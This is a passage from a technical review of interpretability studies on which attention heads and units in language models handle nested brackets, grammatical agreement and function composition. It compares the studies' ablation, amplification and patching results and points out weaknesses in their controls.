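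To score a head, they multiplied its output at the last position by the unembedding matrix. The head was right if the correct token scored highest of the four. Here are the numbers of heads that were right on at least 70 per cent of prompts in one or more cases:

| Model | Heads in total | One case | Two cases | Three cases | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
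| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 1,024 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 169 heads in the table, 145 worked for only one case. Success on one case is weak evidence, because a head that always favours `))))` will get every four-parenthesis prompt right. About 15 heads in GPT-2 XL passed the four-parenthesis case, although the model itself never answered those prompts correctly. Some of those heads may favour `))))` regardless of the prompt.

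A second measure supports this suspicion. Rai and colleagues counted a head as promoting a token if the token's score was at least half of the head's highest score for any token. Most heads promoted closing tokens both when they were correct and when they were not, and none was highly precise.

The 24 heads that worked for two or more cases are more interesting because their preference must change with the prompt. The best was head 0 in layer 30 of CodeLlama, which was right almost every time in all four cases. It did better than the full model, which averaged 96 per cent and fell to 87 per cent with four parentheses.

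This head attends mostly to the name of the first function whose parenthesis is still open, which is `print` in these prompts. That parenthesis is the outermost open bracket, not the top of the stack. Because `print` comes before every `str(`, the vector at its position can't contain information about how many brackets follow. The head's changing preference must come from changes in its attention weights or from information at other positions. The attention map therefore doesn't explain how the head distinguishes one open parenthesis from four, but cutting its attention links one at a time might.

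It's also unclear whether the head tracks nesting. In these prompts, more open parentheses always mean more occurrences of `str` and a longer prompt. With one bracket type, counting is enough to find the answer, and there was no sequential control. A suitable pair would be:

| | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | `print(str(str(454` | `)))` |
| Sequential | `str(7); str(7); print(454` | `)` |

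Both prompts contain three opening parentheses. A head that counts them without subtracting the closed ones would favour `)))` in both, while a head that tracks depth would switch to `)` in the second. The prompts still differ in length, so the researcher would need to add filler to the shorter one.

### Amplifying the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues argue that models make errors because many unreliable heads outweigh a few reliable ones. To test this, they ranked heads by the number of cases each handled and then by how reliably it promoted the right token. They then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0.

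Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's score from 0 to about 100 per cent on both three and four parentheses. Five heads were enough for three parentheses, whereas amplifying 60 feed-forward neurons had no effect. With 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100 per cent on all four cases, except GPT-2 small on four parentheses. The researchers looked for a reason for the exception but didn't find one.

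Accuracy with one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect. Amplifying heads that always favour `))))` should have caused errors in these easier cases, so the amplified heads must, as a group, carry some information about how many parentheses the prompt needs.

The researchers also checked for side effects on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, after amplifying 20 heads:

| Model | Before | After | Change in problems solved |
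|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 30.48% | 29.87% | −1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 11.58% | 17.07% | +9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 10.36% | 10.97% | +1 |

Twenty heads did little harm. With up to 60, the HumanEval scores of CodeLlama and Pythia fell by 1 to 1.5 per cent. These drops are small, but HumanEval measures only general coding ability, so it wouldn't show whether the heads are specific to nesting.

Rai and colleagues amplified the CodeLlama head but didn't remove it, so they showed that strengthening its signal can fix the answer but not that the unmodified model depends on that signal. Other results suggest that no single head is essential. In Pythia 6.9B, either of two separate sets of four heads raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100 per cent.

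Activation patching also ranked the heads differently from the scores above. In GPT-2 medium, amplifying the ten highest-scoring heads gave about 100 per cent accuracy on four parentheses. Also amplifying five heads that patching had identified at earlier positions reduced accuracy to 4 per cent. A head can therefore contribute to a task and still reduce accuracy when amplified, perhaps because later layers depend on its output having a certain strength.

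The scoring method would miss such heads because it measures only what a head adds directly to the final scores. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on direct effects and that their synthetic prompts may exaggerate how well the method works.

### Units for 67 kinds of grammar

The third study covers much more grammar but no brackets. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the BLiMP benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 per cent of residual stream dimensions whose activity at the end of the sentence differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

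They first split the pairs into two halves and searched each separately to check whether the same units appeared. The two searches shared between 63 and 95 per cent of their units, depending on the phenomenon. To control for the sentence templates, they used only the correct sentences and randomly labelled half of them as wrong. The overlap was then 1.03 per cent, about what two random sets of this size would share.

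The random-label control shows that the units aren't just unusually active or variable. But random labels also remove any accidental difference between right and wrong sentences, such as a word or ending that appears only in the wrong ones. Both halves come from the same template, so such a difference would still produce a high overlap. The split-half result shows that the method is reliable for new words, but not necessarily that the units represent grammar.

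The most striking finding was that different kinds of agreement share units. These kinds are subject and verb ("the dogs run"), determiner and noun ("these dogs") and pronoun and antecedent ("the girl saw herself"):

| Comparison | Share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Phenomena within determiner-noun agreement | 68.91% |
| Phenomena within subject-verb agreement | 40.29% |
| Phenomena within pronoun agreement | 23.10% |
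| Different kinds of agreement | 15.26 to 23.17% |
| Agreement and a change of noun or verb | 13.33% |
| Agreement and other grammar | 5.72 to 8.23% |

The fifth row is a second control, in which the researchers replaced a noun or verb with another of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but not the grammar. Its overlap with the agreement units is 13.33 per cent, which, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues point out, is lower than the 15.26 per cent overlap between kinds of agreement. The difference is small, though, and 13.33 per cent is clearly higher than the overlap with other grammar. Some of the shared agreement units may therefore respond to unexpected words more generally.

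No unit appeared in the sets for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, appeared in 52. This fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that grammatical tasks don't all use the same set of components.

Removing the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same kind by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average hides large differences between models, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. It also depends on the ablation:

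| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| Top 1% set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Top 5% set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| Top 1% set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The "average" in the last row is a single number for all the units in a model. In five models it was very close to zero, so replacing units with it was almost the same as zero ablation. The extra damage from replacing random units probably comes mostly from the other two models, GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Replacing each unit with its own average would be a better check.

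These ablations don't show that the shared units serve several kinds of agreement. Showing that would require, for example, removing the units for subject-verb agreement and measuring the damage to pronoun agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational and call for more tests of the shared units.

A separate search covered attention and feed-forward outputs individually. Agreement mostly involved feed-forward units. Attention units were more common for dependencies that can span longer distances, such as the link between "what" and "bought" in "what did she say he bought". This could help narrow the search for nesting heads, but the attention outputs were again measured after the projection.

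### How close any of this comes to a nesting head

The three studies have little in common beyond their broad subject:

| | Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | Rai and colleagues | Kryvosheieva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they located | Units that affect yes-or-no judgements | Heads and neurons that favour the right number of parentheses | Units that respond differently to right and wrong sentences |
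| Smallest part studied | One dimension of a layer's attention or feed-forward output | One head or feed-forward neuron | One dimension of the residual stream |
| Intervention | Replacement with an average | Amplification | Mostly setting to zero |
| Comparison with nesting | Rules about word position | None | None |

None of these studies found a head selective for nesting. Only Rai and colleagues studied heads, and they had no matched sequential prompts. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' comparison used rules about word position rather than clauses or brackets in sequence.

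Newer work has found a single head with a clear grammatical role. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. They patched heads between pairs such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and also replaced head outputs with averages. In Pythia-1B, two heads controlled the choice of verb early in training, but a different head controlled it by the end. Accuracy was already 99.0 per cent after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the model changed heads without relearning the task.

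By the end, that one head and 18 neurons carried most of the agreement signal. They also worked on sentences with relative clauses, which the researchers hadn't used to find them. The same components worked on simple sentences with nothing between the subject and the verb, so the head is better described as carrying the subject's number than as specialising in nesting. Testing it only on relative clauses could have made it look like a nesting head. It could still matter more in nested sentences, which one could test by comparing how much removing it affects agreement in nested and simple sentences.

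*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) used interventions to identify a five-stage circuit for closing brackets in Pythia-1B. The task had four bracket types, so counting open brackets wasn't enough. The model chose the right closing bracket only 59.5 per cent of the time, but 77 per cent of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal at the same position. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86 per cent of the time. The logit difference between closing brackets is therefore a better measure here than accuracy. If the computation takes five stages, a head in one of them may be necessary without performing the whole computation.

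The relevant part may also be smaller than a head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes two small components of one attention output matrix that seem to be active whenever a bracket is open, especially an angle bracket. So far this only describes when they are active.

The CodeLlama head is probably the best candidate for a direct test, because it already handles all four cases. A researcher could replace its output with an average and compare the fall in logit difference on nested prompts and on sequential ones like those above, using the other 31 heads in its layer as controls. If the head mattered only for nested prompts, the researcher could then use several bracket types to test whether it tracks the top of the stack or only the depth.

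## Heads for composing functions and instructions

The bracket heads discussed so far respond to nesting in the prompt. A head for composing functions would instead help the model apply f to the result of g, even in a prompt without nesting, such as "Add 3 to 4, then double the result". A test for such heads needs controls for each step of the computation.

### Separating composition from easier tasks

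Suppose g adds 3, f doubles, and x is 4:

| Prompt | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 to 4, then double the result | 14 | Composition, f(g(x)) |
| Double 4, then add 3 to the result | 11 | The reversed order, g(f(x)) |
| Add 3 to 4 | 7 | The first step alone |
| Double 7 | 14 | The second step alone, with the intermediate result supplied |
| Add 3 to 4. Separately, double 4 | 7 and 8 | Both operations, neither using the other's result |

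Removing a head that specialises in composition should hurt performance much more on the first two rows than on the others. If removing it hurts "Add 3 to 4" just as much, the head helps with addition. If removing it hurts the last row just as much, the head may help with any prompt that contains two instructions.

The reversed order also allows a patching test, in which the researcher copies the head's output from the second prompt into the first and checks whether the answer moves from 14 towards 11. If it does, the head's output may encode the order of the operations or only the number 11. Patching from "Add 5 to 6" helps distinguish these, because it has the same answer but a different computation. The result must depend on the order of the operations, so "add 3, then add 5" would not work.

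A model might also reach 14 without computing 7, by recalling the answer or by working out 2x + 6. To test this, a researcher can replace the model's internal representation of 7 with the representation of 9 from a prompt where x is 6. If the model uses the intermediate result, its answer should change to 18.

All of this requires a model that gets the composed task right, and many small models don't. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but answered only 11 or 12 of the composed questions correctly. They often stopped after the first step, giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

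Researchers disagree about which single-step results a composition head should affect. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) looks for heads that matter when the model has to infer the intermediate result, with or without a second step, but not when the prompt supplies that result. This test finds heads that deliver the intermediate result, but it would also select a head that only recalls the first fact. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) is stricter and selects parts that appear in the circuit for a composed task but in neither single-step circuit. In one model, removing these parts hurt performance on all five composed tasks, while single-step accuracy stayed at 99.5 per cent or higher. We would want a composition head to show this pattern, but the parts removed were neurons and single channels of attention output, not heads.

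### Heads that supply a second step

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied a task in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?". The model has to add the numbers and then add 1. For their main accuracy tests, they kept the right answer out of the examples so that the model couldn't copy it.

The researchers found six important heads in Gemma-2 9B. Given 16 examples, the intact model got 86 per cent of the altered sums right. They then replaced the six heads' outputs with those from a prompt of ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect, but they tested only one random set, and sets matched by layer would have been a fairer control.

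The first step remained intact, so the heads seem to supply the "+1". To check this, the researchers added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which involve no addition. Together with the outputs of three weaker heads, these raised the score of the next number up. Each head contributed a different part of the effect. One promoted x + 1, another promoted every digit above x, and a third suppressed x.

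These heads therefore carry a function that acts on whatever number the model already has. The task is composed because an earlier part of the model has worked out the sum, but the heads can also affect tasks that aren't composed. Replacing the same six heads also disrupted tasks that shift a multiple-choice answer or a letter of the alphabet, and Ye and colleagues found similar groups of heads in three other models. They tested only second steps that involve a shift, and don't claim that the mechanism works for every function.

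Base-8 addition shows how limited this mechanism is. The model sometimes adjusts the ordinary base-10 sum, but it often fails to detect when an adjustment is needed. It got 14 per cent of the sums right when only the last digit had to change and 16 per cent when both digits had to change. It got 93 per cent right when no adjustment was needed, so average accuracy could make the model look as if it had learned base 8.

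### Does the intermediate result appear?

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* looked for the intermediate result in the residual stream, mainly in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. At each layer, the researchers converted the vectors into scores for possible tokens and checked how highly the intermediate result ranked. They used only questions where the model got both single steps right, and to compare tasks, they used only the subset where it also got the composed answer right.

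Whether the intermediate result appeared depended on the task. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared clearly before the Spanish answer. When it had to go from a film to its director's year of birth, the director's name never appeared. When it had to double x + 100, the results were mixed. Overall, 82 per cent of the examples showed either a strong trace of the intermediate result or almost none.

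The trace tended to be weak on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding gave a result close to the answer's embedding. This relationship explained about 65 per cent of the variation between tasks. It fits the idea that the model has learned some composed relations as single facts. But a missing trace is weak evidence that the model skipped a step, because the method detects only the first token of each name, and only if the information is stored in the form the model uses for its output.

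The researchers also patched vectors from the German version of the antonym task into the Spanish one. The score of the correct Spanish answer fell by 0.95, and the score of the Spanish translation of the German prompt's answer rose by 0.20, which suggests that the antonym has a causal role. However, the score of the German answer itself rose by 0.24, so the vectors carried more than the antonym.

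These results are for the residual stream, so they don't identify a head, but other studies have tested heads directly. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) patched heads on 100 two-step questions and found that heads that mainly restored the intermediate result tended to come earlier than heads that mainly restored the answer, though many did both. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) patched a pair of heads in Gemma-2-27B from a prompt about universities and dialling codes into one about cities and capitals. The capital of the university's country then ranked among the model's top ten answers in over 73 per cent of cases. The pair therefore seems to carry the country in a form that the second step can use, although reaching the top ten is a lenient standard.

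Even so, a head can be essential to composition without performing either operation. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a small model's attention fetched the numbers, and the feed-forward network then added them. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The intermediate result of a calculation became the top-ranked token in 63.6 per cent of prompts, always just after a feed-forward network. Removing a head that fetches the numbers would break the calculation even though the head does no arithmetic.

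### A circuit that reorders tokens

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) gives the most complete account of a composition circuit, traced head by head in a very small model. The later journal version, *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026), describes the same architecture and the same numbered heads in the same roles. The 2025 preprint reports the model's accuracy as 98 per cent, and the journal version reports 94. The figures below are from the journal version.

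Each prompt defines some colours and an invented function, then asks a question:

- Definitions: A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- Function: B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

The function S outputs the second argument, then the first, then the second again, so the answer is "blue red blue". The definitions change from prompt to prompt, and the test prompts use new combinations, so the model can't memorise the answers.

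The model has an encoder, which reads the prompt, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Each has two layers with eight heads per attention block. The main heads work as follows:

| Head | Where it attends | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Question-broadcast | From a symbol in the definitions to the same symbol in the question | The symbol's position in the question |
| Primitive-pairing | From a colour to its symbol | That same position, now attached to the colour |
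| Primitive-retrieval and function-retrieval | From a colour in the function's output to its symbol and to S | Two positions, which together show which argument the colour came from |
| RHS-scanner | From the current step of the answer to the same step of the function's output | Which argument is needed next |
| Output | From the current step of the answer to the colour with the matching position | The colour itself |

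In the example, the function's output starts with pink, the colour for D, which is the third symbol in "B S D". The output head therefore looks up the colour for B, the third symbol in "A S B", and writes "blue".

To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information for A and B at the start of the path that attaches positions to colours, and left the other path unchanged. The output head's attention moved to the wrong colour, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Random shuffles of the positions didn't cause the same shift. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers had predicted which wrong answer the model would move towards. But the model still got most answers right because other heads do the same jobs, and removing any single head had no significant effect on performance.

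The circuit copies the pattern of positions from the example and fills in new colours, so it doesn't need to represent what a function means. Linear classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors identified the function no better than chance. This is surprising, because knowing which argument comes first should already rule out some functions, so the result may depend on how the researchers labelled the functions. It still fits the view that the model has no single vector for each function.

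The circuit is also very specialised. Writing "S A B" instead of "A S B" reduced performance to chance, because the model relies on the function always being the second symbol. A second model with more layers, fewer heads per layer and up to five arguments per function reached 96 per cent accuracy and had a similar set of heads.

This task differs from f(g(x)) because replacing symbols with colours and then reordering them gives the same result as reordering first. It therefore has no reversed-order control, and each question uses only one function. The study shows how several heads together can apply a known pattern to new symbols, but not how a model feeds one function's result into another.

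### Moving a computation into another prompt

If a head carries an operation, copying its output into another prompt should make the model perform that operation there. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested this in instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The tasks covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. All were single-step, so the main results are about whether heads carry operations, not about composition.

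Quirke first found heads whose removal hurt one type of task more than the others, then checked whether a classifier could identify the task from their outputs. Next, he removed a head and restored its original output only at the prompt's tokens. If performance recovered, the head's contribution came before the model began its answer. Finally, he copied the head's output from one prompt into another that asked for the opposite operation.

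The first three tests often succeeded and the last one didn't:

| Model and task | Head | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in log-probability of the other prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | Layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | Layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

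The apparent success in the first row came from general information the head was carrying about the source prompt. Copying the head's output from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt made the addition prompt's answer much more likely, but a control in which both prompts asked for the same operation also raised the source prompt's answer, by 1.338.

Part of another Qwen head seemed to encode the general idea of choosing the largest or closest item. Patching that part made the source prompt's answer more likely. However, a second control, which used source prompts with the same answer but a different operation, could have about as large an effect, and no answers changed on the most closely balanced prompts.

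The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. These included all three models and all five types of task, but each type had only 25 prompts built from fixed templates. Quirke also notes that the head results lack complete confidence intervals, and that feed-forward networks or larger groups of heads might carry the operation instead.

Some transfers worked in the positive controls. Adding a task vector to Qwen raised its success rate from 26.7 to 80.0 per cent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly specified the opposite task. Quirke also trained a small model on addition and subtraction with three seeds. In the one seed that formed a compact signal for the operation, changing that signal raised the rate of switched answers from 4 to 94 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the strongest control. Neither experiment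 tested an attention head against an explicit instruction in a large model, so the failed transfers don't prove that no head carries an operation.

An explicit instruction also makes the test very demanding, because the destination prompt still contains the word for its own operation and all the other heads can read it. The "+1" heads were tested with less competing information, in prompts such as "2=2, 3=", and the researchers measured changes in scores instead of requiring a different answer.

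The heads with the largest effects may also be the wrong ones to transfer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared heads that strongly affect the answer with heads that represent a concept the same way across prompt formats. The top 20 heads of each kind had almost no overlap.

Quirke tested composed arithmetic in Qwen, with problems such as (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c, but intervened on a direction in the residual stream rather than on a head. The direction clearly distinguished addition from subtraction, but adding it never produced the answer for the other operation in 32 attempts each way. The true success rate could still be as high as 10.9 per cent. For one of the two switches between operations, the intervention barely changed the output, so that null result is weaker. The same test in Llama failed its initial checks and gave no evidence either way.

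### Screening heads for composed tasks

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) asked whether attention patterns identify the heads that matter for more complex tasks. Xu tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, the last of which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. The four tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a year later than a given one, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city.

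For each task, Xu selected heads that attend to the relevant word, such as the city of the person in question. He also tested general sets, including heads that attend to the previous token. He then replaced each set's outputs with averages. The table shows the main set in each case and the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the right name, −18 |
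| Later year | Task heads, −69 | Task heads, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Task heads, −38 | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Person and city | Task heads, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Some of these effects are convincing. Removing the year heads in Pythia lowered accuracy by 69 points, while removing ten random sets of heads from the same layers had no effect. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the right name lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random sets. But the table of controls with ten random sets doesn't include the sets of previous-token heads, whose removal had several of the largest effects.

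Xu concludes that the method works across models but the heads it finds don't carry over. This is broadly right, but he goes too far in saying that no two cases share the same main set at a similar strength. Previous-token heads were the main set for people and cities in both OLMo and OLMoE, with fairly similar effects. He also suggests that models like OLMoE build complex tasks on previous-token heads, but so far the evidence comes from only three tasks in one such model.

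The screening failed in several ways. In Pythia, the heads that attend to the right name looked ideal, but removing them raised accuracy by 7 points. In OLMo, the sequence heads were all in the first layer, where removing random heads already lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, so the 81-point drop from removing the sequence heads is much weaker evidence that they are specialised. In OLMo's year task, removing the task heads barely changed accuracy but lowered the logit difference by 1.98, an effect that measuring accuracy alone would have missed.

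The strangest result was for people and cities in Pythia, where removing five heads raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. Four of them attend mainly to the first token. When Xu excluded all heads of that kind and selected again, removing the new set lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter didn't help in OLMo, where some heads that attend mainly to the first token also contribute to accuracy. Xu therefore recommends removing the heads one at a time. In OLMo, this showed that three of the five original heads helped, one interfered and one had no effect.

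These tasks are only loosely composed, and Xu didn't test their steps separately. The city task could easily be turned into a proper test of composition. After "Anna lives in Lima. Ben lives in Cairo", the model could complete "Anna lives in the country of" with "Peru". The single-step controls would be "Anna lives in" and "Lima is in the country of". A head that mattered for the composed prompt but for neither control would be a much better candidate for composition than any head in the table.
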